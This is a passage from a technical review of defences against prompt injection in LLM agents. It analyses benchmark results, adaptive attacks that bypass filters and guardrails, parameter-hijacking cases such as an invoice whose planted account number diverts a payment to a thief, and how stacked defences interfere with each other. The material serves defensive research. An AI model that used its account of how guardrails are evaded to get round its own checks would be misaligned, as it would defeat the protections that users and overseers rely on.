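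The 63.7% figure is approximate, since it appears to come from the validator's log. The validator would count a summary that merely reports an address in the email as a leak, and it might miss a planted request that has no address or familiar phrase. Turning on blocking would stop some planted content, but also summaries that contain a colleague's genuine address. Cheng and Tsao didn't measure how often that would happen.

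The tests also didn't measure benign utility. The users wanted only summaries and answers, so no task required the agent to send email, and removing the tool for sending it would have stopped every attack. The experiment provides no evidence on how well the two agents would handle a task such as replying to the plumber, where the actor needs both that tool and details from the email.

### How much of the drop could be chance?

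Cheng and Tsao give the undefended agent an attack success rate of 100% because they kept only the 649 attacks that had succeeded once. They report no second run without a defence. A language model can respond differently to the same email on different runs, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

Suppose each of the 22,899 attacks has its own chance of success on any run, and that these chances have mean m and variance v. If testers select the attacks that succeed once and run them again, the expected success rate is

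m + v/m.

Here m is 2.83%. If every attack has the same chance of success, v is zero and about 18 of the 649 would succeed again. If each attack either always works or never works, all 649 would succeed again. The missing baseline could be anywhere between about 18 and 649.

Other experiments do little to narrow the range. In a US government test, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so many attacks that failed at first must have worked later. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, and Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* summarises it. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), by contrast, three runs of the same attacks gave matching results in 506 of 510 cases. That experiment used a model that chooses between fixed options, so its results may be more stable than those of an agent that writes its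 own tool calls.

Using two agents still helps under the least favourable assumption, which is that 18 attacks would have succeeded again without a defence. At that rate, the chance of seeing two or fewer successes is about two in a million. But the improvement would be about ninefold, not the 323-fold that Cheng and Tsao report.

The result for JSON formatting alone is much less certain. With formatting, 92 attacks succeeded, which is an improvement only if more than 14% of the attacks would have worked again without it. If the true baseline was close to 18 successes, the formatted agent did worse than the undefended one. Running the 649 attacks again on the original agent would settle this.

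Comparisons between the defences are safer, because Cheng and Tsao selected the attacks first and then tested all three defences on them. Two agents clearly did better than JSON formatting alone. It is unclear whether adding JSON formatting to two agents helps, since a defence that lets through 2 attacks in 649 on average would let through none in about one test in seven.

Cheng and Tsao estimate that 0.009% of attacks succeed against two agents, dividing the 2 successes by all 22,899 attacks. This assumes that the 22,250 attacks they left out, which had failed against the single agent, would also fail against two. But some might have failed by chance, and others might work better through a summary.

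The 2.83% baseline may also be specific to this set-up. *LLMail-Inject*, the contest organisers' paper (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), reports a 47% attack success rate for GPT-5 mini on replayed attacks from the contest. Differences in the attacks chosen and the agent's design may explain the gap, but a builder can't assume that an undefended agent will resist 97% of these emails.

### What these parsers miss

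A parser run by a language model reads the hostile text, so an attacker can target the parser instead of the agent. With ParseData, a hijacked parser could write almost anything into the listed values, because the language model itself applies the format and limits. The agent then reads those values with all its tools available. A hijacked reader in the OpenClaw experiment could also write anything into the summary.

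Checking the output with ordinary code helps, but how much depends on what the code checks. The simplest JSON check confirms only that the text is well formed, with its brackets and quotation marks in the right places. AgentSys uses this kind of check, so its main agent accepts any return value that parses as a JSON object, even if the fields don't match those it requested. A stricter check compares the fields and their types with a schema, a description of the expected structure. It could reject a sentence where the schema requires a number, but it would accept any sentence in a text field.

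Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even a field for a person's name can carry planted instructions. Code could limit the length of a name or require a date to be in a standard format, which would leave an attacker less room for instructions. Such limits are hard to apply to the body of an email that the user wants summarised, and typed parsers avoid this problem only by not allowing free text.

A strict schema, like a typed parser, still lets through false values. In version B, ParseData accurately copies the thief's account number and the agent pays the thief. CheckTool also lets the account number through if the invoice doesn't trigger a payment call. If the invoice does trigger one, CheckTool may remove the payment details, but it may do the same to genuine invoices.

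Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't stop parameter hijacking. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a Doctor John, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the correct format, and the agent uses only the tool that the user wanted. They leave the problem to future work and note that AgentDojo focuses on unauthorised tool calls, so their low attack success rates are little evidence of how the defence handles parameter hijacking.

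Parsing might even make version B harder to detect. An agent that reads the whole email could notice that it comes from an unfamiliar address or that the plumber has supposedly just changed banks. Parsing removes those clues if it gives the agent only an account number and a sum.

### Tests of parameter hijacking

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) introduced FactAuthBench, a benchmark for this kind of attack. It extends AgentDojo with 144 cases, each run with and without an attack. The attacker can write in places such as emails, reviews and payment notes, but cannot alter protected records. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a tool call that the agent executes. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 93.1% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% with GPT-4o.

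The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B. IPIGuard plans the agent's tool calls in advance, and AttriGuard replays the agent's steps to check whether untrusted content caused a call. Wang, Ma and colleagues propose the defence AuthorityFlow.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| MELON | 79.2% | 86.8% |
| AttriGuard | 73.6% | 86.1% |
| Repeated request | 72.2% | 91.7% |
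| Spotlighting | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| IPIGuard | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| DRIFT | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |

The comparison does not include ParseData or CheckTool, but one result suggests how a parser would do. AuthorityFlow checks whether the text the agent read supports each important value in a tool call, and whether the user's task gives that source the authority to set the value. When Wang, Ma and colleagues removed the authority check, attacks succeeded in 62.5% of cases. A parser that copies values accurately ensures at most that the text supports them, so it would probably let through many of these attacks.

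Putting the data into named fields beforehand doesn't solve the problem. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, including against attacks that target parameters and are planted in JSON tool logs and web pages. These attacks succeeded against an undefended gpt-oss-20b in 59% of the JSON cases and 96% of the web-page cases. The defence reduced the rates to 4.5% and 13.5%, both higher than the rates for attacks that tried to make the model call another tool.

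AuthorityFlow could stop version B if the user keeps a protected record of the plumber's account. It could then treat that record as the authority and the invoice only as evidence that a payment is due. If the only account number is on the invoice, AuthorityFlow must either trust that number or block the payment.

*CapLite* (2026) describes a stricter rule that needs no judgement about sources. Ordinary code accepts a recipient, account or amount only if the user stated it in the request. If the user asks the agent to pay £200 to a particular account, the rule protects them from version B, whatever the invoice contains. But if the user only asks it to pay the plumber, the rule blocks the payment even when the invoice is genuine, because the user stated no account number. CapLite also leaves free text unconstrained, so planted content could still affect the wording of a message that the agent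 sends to the right person.

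## Tests against attackers who adapt

A fixed attack can show that a defence is weak, but a real attacker can study the defence first and write a different attack. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The principle goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. It suits agent defences well because developers publish many of them, and an attacker can buy the commercial ones and test attacks on them.

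In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that LLM researchers have neglected a lesson from work on image classifiers, where small variations on known attacks regularly broke newly published defences. They want testers to adapt their attacks to each defence and devote substantial resources to strengthening those attacks.

The word "adaptive" covers two different abilities. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know how a defence works from attackers who revise their text after each response. An attacker might have either ability without the other.

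Fixed attacks remain better for comparing defences, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses them for that reason. Adaptive attacks can prove that a defence can fail, but their results depend on the attacker's skill and effort, so a defence may hold only because the attacker gave up too soon.

### Twelve defences, one at a time

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences individually and got past most of them in over 90% of cases. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

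Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce harmful content. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. We can learn little about agents from these results, because a jailbreak doesn't involve text planted by a third party.

The other ten defend against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested two of them, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on tasks without tools and bypassed both in every case they tried. They tested the remaining eight on 80 attacked cases from AgentDojo's Workspace, Slack and Travel domains. One of the eight, Meta SecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. A fixed attack succeeded against it 5% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

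The table shows the other seven defences, including Model Armor, Google's commercial filter. All figures are percentages. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table gives only the result of the adaptive attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, benign utility |
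|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Repeated request | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise their results for Spotlighting and the repeated request as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in over a fifth of cases against either defence. Adaptive attacks were more consistent, succeeding in 95% or more of cases on three of the four models tested, all except GPT-5 Mini.

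Of the four filters (Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI, Model Armor and PIGuard), PIGuard resisted the adaptive attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Prompt Guard 2 barely reduced utility but stopped only 6% of the adaptive attacks. The same trade-off appeared with fixed attacks, but the filters offer much less protection against adaptive ones.

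The right baseline for all these figures is the attack success rate without a defence. Spotlighting made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 100% to 99%. It may have helped GPT-5 Mini, where the rate fell from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger effort would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't show this.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. This suggests that the automated results understate what a determined group could do, but it doesn't prove that people are better attackers, because hundreds of people had more chances than one automated run.

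### Microsoft's email contest

LLMail-Inject, the contest whose emails Cheng and Tsao reused, ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that 839 people submitted 461,640 emails, each designed to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. Participants knew which defences they faced and roughly how they worked, and they learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded. They didn't see the assistant's reply or the exact name of its email tool.

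Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase achieved everything the attacker needed. Because teams often made hundreds of attempts at one level, Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to measure the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for the level where the attacker had to extract a confidential figure from an assistant running GPT-4o mini. TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for signs that outside text has changed the model's task.

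| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

Combining the defences roughly halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single defence. Multiplying the four separate rates would predict 4.4%, about a quarter of the actual figure. Skill probably explains part of the gap, since a team that can beat one defence is more likely to beat the others. Teams also chose which levels to attempt, so the strongest teams may have concentrated on the hardest levels.

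In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, partly by blocking close copies of earlier attacks. No team then beat the full set of defences when it protected GPT-4o mini. At least three teams beat the full set when it protected Phi-3, a weaker open model, so the success with GPT-4o mini was partly due to the model itself. The organisers changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change helped most.

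The contest also shows that a fixed test can make a defence look much stronger than it is against attackers who adapt. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the email tool, the LLM judge caught 99.4% of them. Yet nearly a third of the teams that attacked the judge directly on the level above got past it. Most of the replayed emails came from attempts on other levels, where attackers did not need to fool the judge.

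Evading a detector seems to make an attack less effective. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of the emails they didn't flag. Participants sent some harmless emails to probe the defences, which exaggerates the difference, but the pattern fits the idea that making an attack look innocent also makes it less persuasive.

The full combination flagged 10% of 1,000 genuine workplace emails from Enron, while the individual detectors flagged between 0% and 5.7%. If these errors were independent, about two-thirds of requests to summarise ten emails would set off a false alarm. Abdelnabi and colleagues accept that this is too many for real use. The system that allowed no successful attacks in the second phase would therefore need further adjustment before anyone could rely on it for ordinary work.

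### Web agents that read the screen

Some agents browse by looking at screenshots, which gives attackers another place to plant text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark that places pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looks like a routine notice, but its button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls.

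As in version B of the invoice attack, the destination doesn't appear in the screenshot, so a defence that inspects only the screenshot lacks the evidence it needs.

An attack counted as successful if the agent typed into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded a file before any alarm. The attacker could try up to ten versions of a page against each defence. The resulting attacks succeeded in an average of 91.9% of runs across ten defences for agents that see only screenshots, and 92.0% across 11 defences for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

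These averages overstate the effect of adaptation. Fixed attacks had already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs without a defence, and most of the defences hardly lowered those rates. Adaptation mattered mainly against the few defences that lowered them substantially, as the table shows.

| Defence | Screenshot agent: fixed | Screenshot agent: adaptive | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: adaptive |
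|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (examines the screenshot) | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| ICD (gives the agent examples of refusals) | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| DeAction (compares each action with the task) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B (classifies the page) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard's good results against fixed attacks were partly accidental, because many of its alarms on the browser agent came from plain borders in the screenshots, which made the images look suspiciously simple. DeAction held up best on the browser agent, but it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

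Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It stopped every fixed attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and 77% for the other. They don't report testing the retrained detector against new adaptive attacks, so its perfect score covers only fixed ones. All the main tests used one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger agent might be harder to fool.

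### Policy engines and parsers

None of these tests covers designs that limit what an agent can do regardless of what it reads. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, ToolFilter and IPIGuard because these systems choose their tools or plan before reading untrusted content, so the attacks would fail in most of the chosen test cases. This reasoning is based on how the systems are designed, not on test results, and it doesn't cover tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. They recommend testing such designs on those tasks.

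A few tests from 2026 begin to fill the gap in evidence about attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy engine Progent. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack on the language model that updates Progent's policy succeeded in 2.6%.

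This is encouraging but weak evidence. The averages include the Workspace domain, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. In Banking, the adaptive attack raised successes from about one to about three in 72 cases, and in Slack it lowered them from about four to about two in 40. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that their attack may have been less persuasive to the agent than the fixed one. They did not try an attack that uses only permitted tools, as version B does. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of the same kind.

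*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests CoDA, another system that holds an agent to a policy. No adaptive attack succeeded when CoDA had the correct policy. When a language model selected the policy instead, attacks breached about 10% of the Banking scenarios and none in the other three domains.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast across more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The code presumably had a list of the secrets to look for.

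LLM-based parsers have barely been tested against adaptive attackers. Yu and colleagues tested ParseData and CheckTool with only three fixed attacks. The emails in the OpenClaw experiment came from people who were adapting to other defences, so they were also fixed attacks when used against the two-agent design. Neither experiment shows how often an attack aimed at the parser would work.

The nearest evidence comes from tools that remove suspicious or irrelevant passages. *MINE* (2026) tested its own relevance filter against attacks designed with full knowledge of how the filter works. They succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one set of documents and 23.2% on a version with longer contexts. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports a success rate below 1% for attacks that its developers wrote by hand, although some automated attacks got through. These are probably low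 estimates, because developers have less reason than outsiders to keep trying until their own defence breaks.

### How many tries does a real attacker get?

Defenders can reply that these tests are too generous to the attacker. DataFilter's developers call full knowledge of the defence "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". The LLMail-Inject contest didn't penalise failed attempts, and Nasr and colleagues let their automated attacker see each filter's confidence scores. Outside these tests, an attacker who sends hundreds of strange emails to one person gets much less feedback and may be noticed.

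On this view, a breakable layer is still useful if it makes an attack slower and easier to detect. In LLMail-Inject, successful teams needed an average of 89 tries before they beat the text classifier and 506 before they beat the LLM judge, although the numbers varied enormously between teams. Limiting tries also helps. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 66% of attacks at the full budget and 87% when the attacker had only 150 queries. That test covered models without separate guardrails.

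Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it in a day. Their attacks needed far less computation than that. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. With GPT-5 Mini and a defence, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. These figures leave out attacks that had not succeeded after 800 queries, but a limit of 150 would still have allowed at least half of the successful attacks.

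An attacker can also practise on an agent other than the target. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had worked against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others with the same defences. On average, 84% to 95% succeeded. Query limits and logs of failed attempts on the target would not catch this practice.

The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for a private defence that outsiders can't copy, with someone watching for failed attacks. It is much weaker for a popular filter, because an attacker can install the same filter, test attacks on it, and send the victim only one that works.

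### From single defences to stacks

Breaking each defence separately doesn't show how easily an attacker could break them all together. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks succeeded in 99% of cases against Spotlighting and 71% against PIGuard. These figures would imply a success rate of at least 70% against the pair only if they described the same attacks, but the attacker wrote different text for each defence. An attacker facing both needs one text that beats both, and PIGuard might detect the text that beat Spotlighting.

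Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but they give no success rates for combined filters. They did test filters together with another defence, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections that served as the agent's model. With PIGuard as the filter, adaptive attacks succeeded in 61% of cases against ordinary Llama and 64% against Meta SecAlign, so the training added no measurable protection. With MELON, the training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 23% to 0%, but it cut the adaptive attack's rate only from 95% to 84%.

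## Experiments on whole defence stacks

Testing a defence alone cannot show how it affects the others in a stack. One defence may delete a sentence that another needs, or rewrite a value that a tool expects. To measure such effects, *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences alone and together, in 66 configurations and more than 26,000 agent runs.

### Taking a stack apart

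Stacking one to four of the 13 defences gives 19,045 possible stacks, counting different orders separately. Chen and colleagues tested five stacks of four that together include all 13 defences, along with every smaller stack made by removing defences from those five. Without duplicates, this gives 13 single defences, 27 pairs, 20 triples and the five full stacks, plus the undefended agent.

Every configuration used the same agent model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), AgentDojo tasks and six fixed attacks. Each had 40 runs without an attack and 240 with one. Comparing a stack with and without one defence therefore shows what that defence adds to that stack.

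The table breaks down a stack of four defences by component. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, TaskShield checks each proposed tool call, and PromptArmor and CommandSans clean tool results.

| Defences in use | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Spotlighting | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% | 9.2% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% | 8.8% |
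| Spotlighting, TaskShield | 72.5% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting, CommandSans | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| All except CommandSans | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| All except TaskShield | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| All except Spotlighting | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| All except PromptArmor | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| All four | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The full stack completed 2 of 40 tasks (5%). If each defence had caused the same share of tasks to fail as it did alone, independently of the others, the stack would have completed about 40%, so much of the loss came from combining the defences.

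Without CommandSans, the stack completed 23 of 40 tasks instead of 2, and one of 240 attacks succeeded instead of none. Adding CommandSans as the last layer would therefore lose 21 tasks and might not improve security, since a difference of one attack could easily be chance. Yet CommandSans lost only three tasks when it ran alone. Adding a defence could even restore utility: benign utility rose from 20% to 52.5% when PromptArmor was added to Spotlighting and CommandSans.

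The smaller stacks keep the order of the full stack, so no two of the 66 configurations have the same defences in different orders. The study's evidence about order comes from a few separate comparisons of individual tasks.

### A light pair and a heavy stack

One of the best results came from only two defences: delimiters, which mark where external content begins and ends, and ToolFilter, which limits the available tools. The table compares this pair with the four-defence stack and with CaMeL and MELON, which change how the agent plans or runs. The fourth column gives the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent made any call that can change something, such as sending a message, even if the user wanted that call.

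| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Attacked runs with a state-changing call | Tokens used (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| Four-defence stack | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |
| MELON | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

The pair used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, probably because ToolFilter gave the model fewer tool descriptions. The four-defence stack used three times as many tokens and completed almost no work. It made no state-changing calls in any attacked run, for the attacker or the user, so its 0% attack success rate resembles that of an agent that does nothing.

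The difference between 0.4% and 0.0% is one successful attack in 240 runs. Zero successes in 240 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1.25%. The runs provide less evidence if the six attacks on a task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the runs would count as only 40 independent runs, and the true rate could be about 7%. The results therefore don't show that the heavy stack is more secure than the light pair.

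The pair's 77.5% benign utility is probably an overestimate, because the pair stood out among dozens of configurations and may have done so partly by luck. Chen and colleagues later doubled the sample. In the new runs alone, the pair completed 25 of 40 tasks and the undefended agent completed 31, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 2.5. The gap was also 15 points with two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

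The heavy stack's loss of utility also depends on the model. It completed 6.3% of tasks in the enlarged Gemini sample, but 47.5% with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It was still the worst of the stacks tested on those two models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 0.8% of fixed attacks succeeded without any defence, so the light pair stopped only about two attacks in 240, while reducing benign utility by 15 points.

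AgentDojo's predictable tasks also suit ToolFilter, which by itself left benign utility at 8% on AgentDyn. The pair is therefore a reasonable choice for predictable tasks, but it may fail on open-ended ones. It also offers little protection against version B of the invoice attack.

### Fewer state-changing calls with CaMeL and MELON

CaMeL and MELON prevented every fixed attack, and neither had a state-changing call in any attacked run. The light pair had such calls in nearly half of its attacked runs. The 0% rate is not clearly an advantage, because many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to send or change something. If the rate is accurate, neither agent made a payment or sent a message in 240 attacked runs, even when the user requested it, so both would have failed tasks that required these actions. The log may also have missed some calls, since each system ran in its own architecture.

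Stacking further defences on MELON didn't clearly improve it. With Spotlighting, benign utility rose from 50% to 55%, but 0.8% of attacks succeeded and state-changing calls appeared in 34% of attacked runs. With ToolFilter, no attack succeeded, but benign utility fell to 25%.

### Why the heavy stack failed

Chen and colleagues examined all 38 tasks that the four-defence stack failed without an attack. Three of the researchers compared each failed run with runs of the same task under the single defences and smaller stacks, and settled disagreements by discussion. They classified the failures as follows:

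| Cause | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| The restrictions of several defences combined, although no single defence caused the failure | 18 |
| One defence changed or removed information that another used | 12 |
| A single defence caused the same failure by itself | 6 |
| Unclear | 2 |

By this count, 30 of the 38 failures (79%) came from interactions. The share is approximate because the classification has no category for failures on tasks that the agent also failed without any defence. The undefended agent failed 8 of the 40 tasks, so at least 6 of the heavy stack's 38 failures were of this kind. They may be among the six failures attributed to a single defence, but the table doesn't show this.

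The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call. The agent program requires the model to name a tool in JSON, but the model often wrote something else after the defences had altered its input. This may explain why the stack did much better with other models, which might keep to the required format even when their input is messy.

### Interference at the handoffs

The individual runs show three ways in which one defence can disrupt another or the tool that comes after it.

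A defence can remove information that the agent or another defence needs. In one task, a user asks the agent to find the most active person on Slack and send them an exact message beginning with "Congrats". Paraphrasing, a defence that rewrites text to disrupt planted instructions, also rewrites the user's request and changes "Congrats" to "Congratulations". The agent finds the right person but sends the wrong message. In a similar task, TaskShield also received the paraphrased request, so it had no access to the original wording. Giving the agent and TaskShield the original request fixed the problem.

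TaskShield can also block a correct action when it lacks the evidence to verify it. In another Slack task, the agent read the membership lists of four channels to find the largest, then tried to post there. TaskShield never received the lists, so it could not verify the choice and refused the call. Forwarding the lists to TaskShield fixed the task in three repeated comparisons, and removing them again brought back the refusal. The same failure occurred when TaskShield ran alone, so the other defences did not cause it.

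Running defences in the wrong order can make a task fail. In one task, the agent has to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans ignores strings shorter than eight characters, so it would normally leave this seven-character title unchanged. But when Spotlighting ran first, it added an eight-character marker after each word, which made the title 23 characters long. CommandSans then misclassified "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, and the agent wrote only "me". When CommandSans ran first, the agent copied the title correctly, both in the first comparison and in three repetitions.

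The wrong order can also waste money without causing an error. In an account update, Spotlighting ran first and made the names "Emma" and "Johnson" long enough for CommandSans to process. Running CommandSans first reduced the number of model calls from 28 to 22, with the same result for the user.

Spotlighting can break a task by marking text that should stay unchanged. In one task, an agent looked up a file with the ID "3" to add text to it. Spotlighting marked the ID as if it were ordinary prose, and when the agent passed the marked ID to the file tool, the tool reported that no such file existed. Exempting file IDs from marking fixed the task.

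The exemption has to come before the marking. In a related test, Chen and colleagues told CommandSans to leave IDs alone, but this had no effect because the IDs already contained a marker, so they no longer looked like numbers. The same could happen to the account number on an invoice, and the bank would reject a marked number whether it belonged to the plumber or the thief.

One defence can also remove text that another inserts. In a banking task, CommandSans deleted all 13 reminders that the repeated-request defence had added. In a travel task, it removed the delimiters from 8 of 26 tool results. An attack success rate might not reveal either problem, because the stack would still run and might still stop the attacks in the test.

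### Repairs and composition rules

Chen and colleagues repaired the four-defence stack by recording where each piece of cleaned text came from and its place in the original data. Benign utility rose from 5% to 35% and utility under attack from 7% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded in 240 runs. State-changing calls reappeared in 12.5% of attacked runs because the agent could again do some of the user's work.

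Repairing the stack improved it greatly, but removing CommandSans worked better. With the other three defences and no repair, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks, and with only Spotlighting and TaskShield it completed 72.5%. Each of these smaller stacks let through one attack in 240. Similar repairs to two other stacks raised benign utility by 7.5 percentage points (three tasks) and 2.5 points (one task).

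Some losses could not be repaired, because a record of where a value came from cannot restore the value once a defence has deleted it. For example, PromptArmor and CommandSans together removed details that the agent needed for an invitation. Reversing their order didn't help, and neither did running both on the original text and merging their edits.

From 12 such cases, the researchers drew up ten rules, and they added one more for choosing a stack. The rules include:

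- Keep the user's original request available wherever a defence or the agent makes a decision.
- Keep each tool call together with its parameters and results.
- Check whether one defence's changes push text past a length limit or threshold in another.
- Protect IDs, file paths and fixed choices from rewriting.
- Separate trusted markers and reminders from external content before cleaning.

They then asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair six pairs of defences that they hadn't used to develop the rules. Codex had only the source code in one condition, the source code and the earlier repair cases in another, and the source code and the rules in a third.

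| Codex's guidance | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Source code | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and earlier cases | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

The rules helped partly by preventing Codex from damaging a stack that already worked. Before any repair, one pair completed every task that was not under attack. After Codex changed it using the source code alone, it completed only 71% of them. When Codex had the rules, the pair still completed them all.

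The "unseen" pairs were partly familiar, since each contains Paraphrasing, Spotlighting or CommandSans, all of which appear in the cases behind the rules. The test also used only eight AgentDojo tasks and stacks of two defences, so it doesn't show that the rules work for larger stacks or new kinds of defence. It doesn't show a gain in security either, because no attack succeeded in the scored runs even before the repairs. For choosing an initial stack, the rules were no better than source code alone. Both ranked a suitable stack first in six of nine attempts, while the earlier cases did so in all nine.

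### Attacks tailored to each stack

If a heavy stack is worth using, it should better resist an attacker who knows how it works. Chen and colleagues tested three stacks with attacks written for each stack's defences and their order, with 100 attacked runs per stack. They then replayed the same attacks on the undefended agent.

| Stack | Success against the stack | Success against the undefended agent |
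|---|---|---|
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 11% | 44% |
| Four-defence stack | 8% | 14% |

The light pair and the heavy stack both reached 8%, compared with 0.4% and 0% under fixed attacks. With 100 runs, the true rate for either could be between about 4% and 15%, so the two could differ moderately.

Each stack faced a different set of attacks, which complicates the comparison. Attacks succeeded most often against TaskShield and CommandSans, but those attacks were also the most successful without a defence, and the two defences reduced their success rate by three quarters. The heavy stack reduced the success rate of the attacks it faced by less than half. Those attacks may have been weaker in general because their author was trying to get past four defences at once.

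The researchers also had a model search for attacks automatically, with up to five attempts per task. It found one successful attack against each stack, out of 10 tasks for the light pair, 8 for TaskShield and CommandSans, and 10 for the heavy stack. One success in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The search used only tasks that all three stacks could complete without an attack, so it tested the heavy stack only on the unusual tasks where it still worked.

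Many of the attacks the search selected looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or updated contact links. They are closer to version B of the invoice attack than to version A. None of the four defences in the heavy stack checks such data against an independent record, so adding more defences of the same kinds would probably not help much.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, combined a hardened prompt with a check on the model's answer, but tested only chat models without tools. On a small Qwen model, fixed attacks succeeded in 9.7% of cases, while an adaptive attacker with ten attempts succeeded in 45.0%. With the best single defence, the corresponding rates were 20.3% and 56.7%. The layers still helped against the adaptive attacker, but the relative reduction was much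 smaller, and false refusals rose by 10 percentage points.

### When one layer does most of the work

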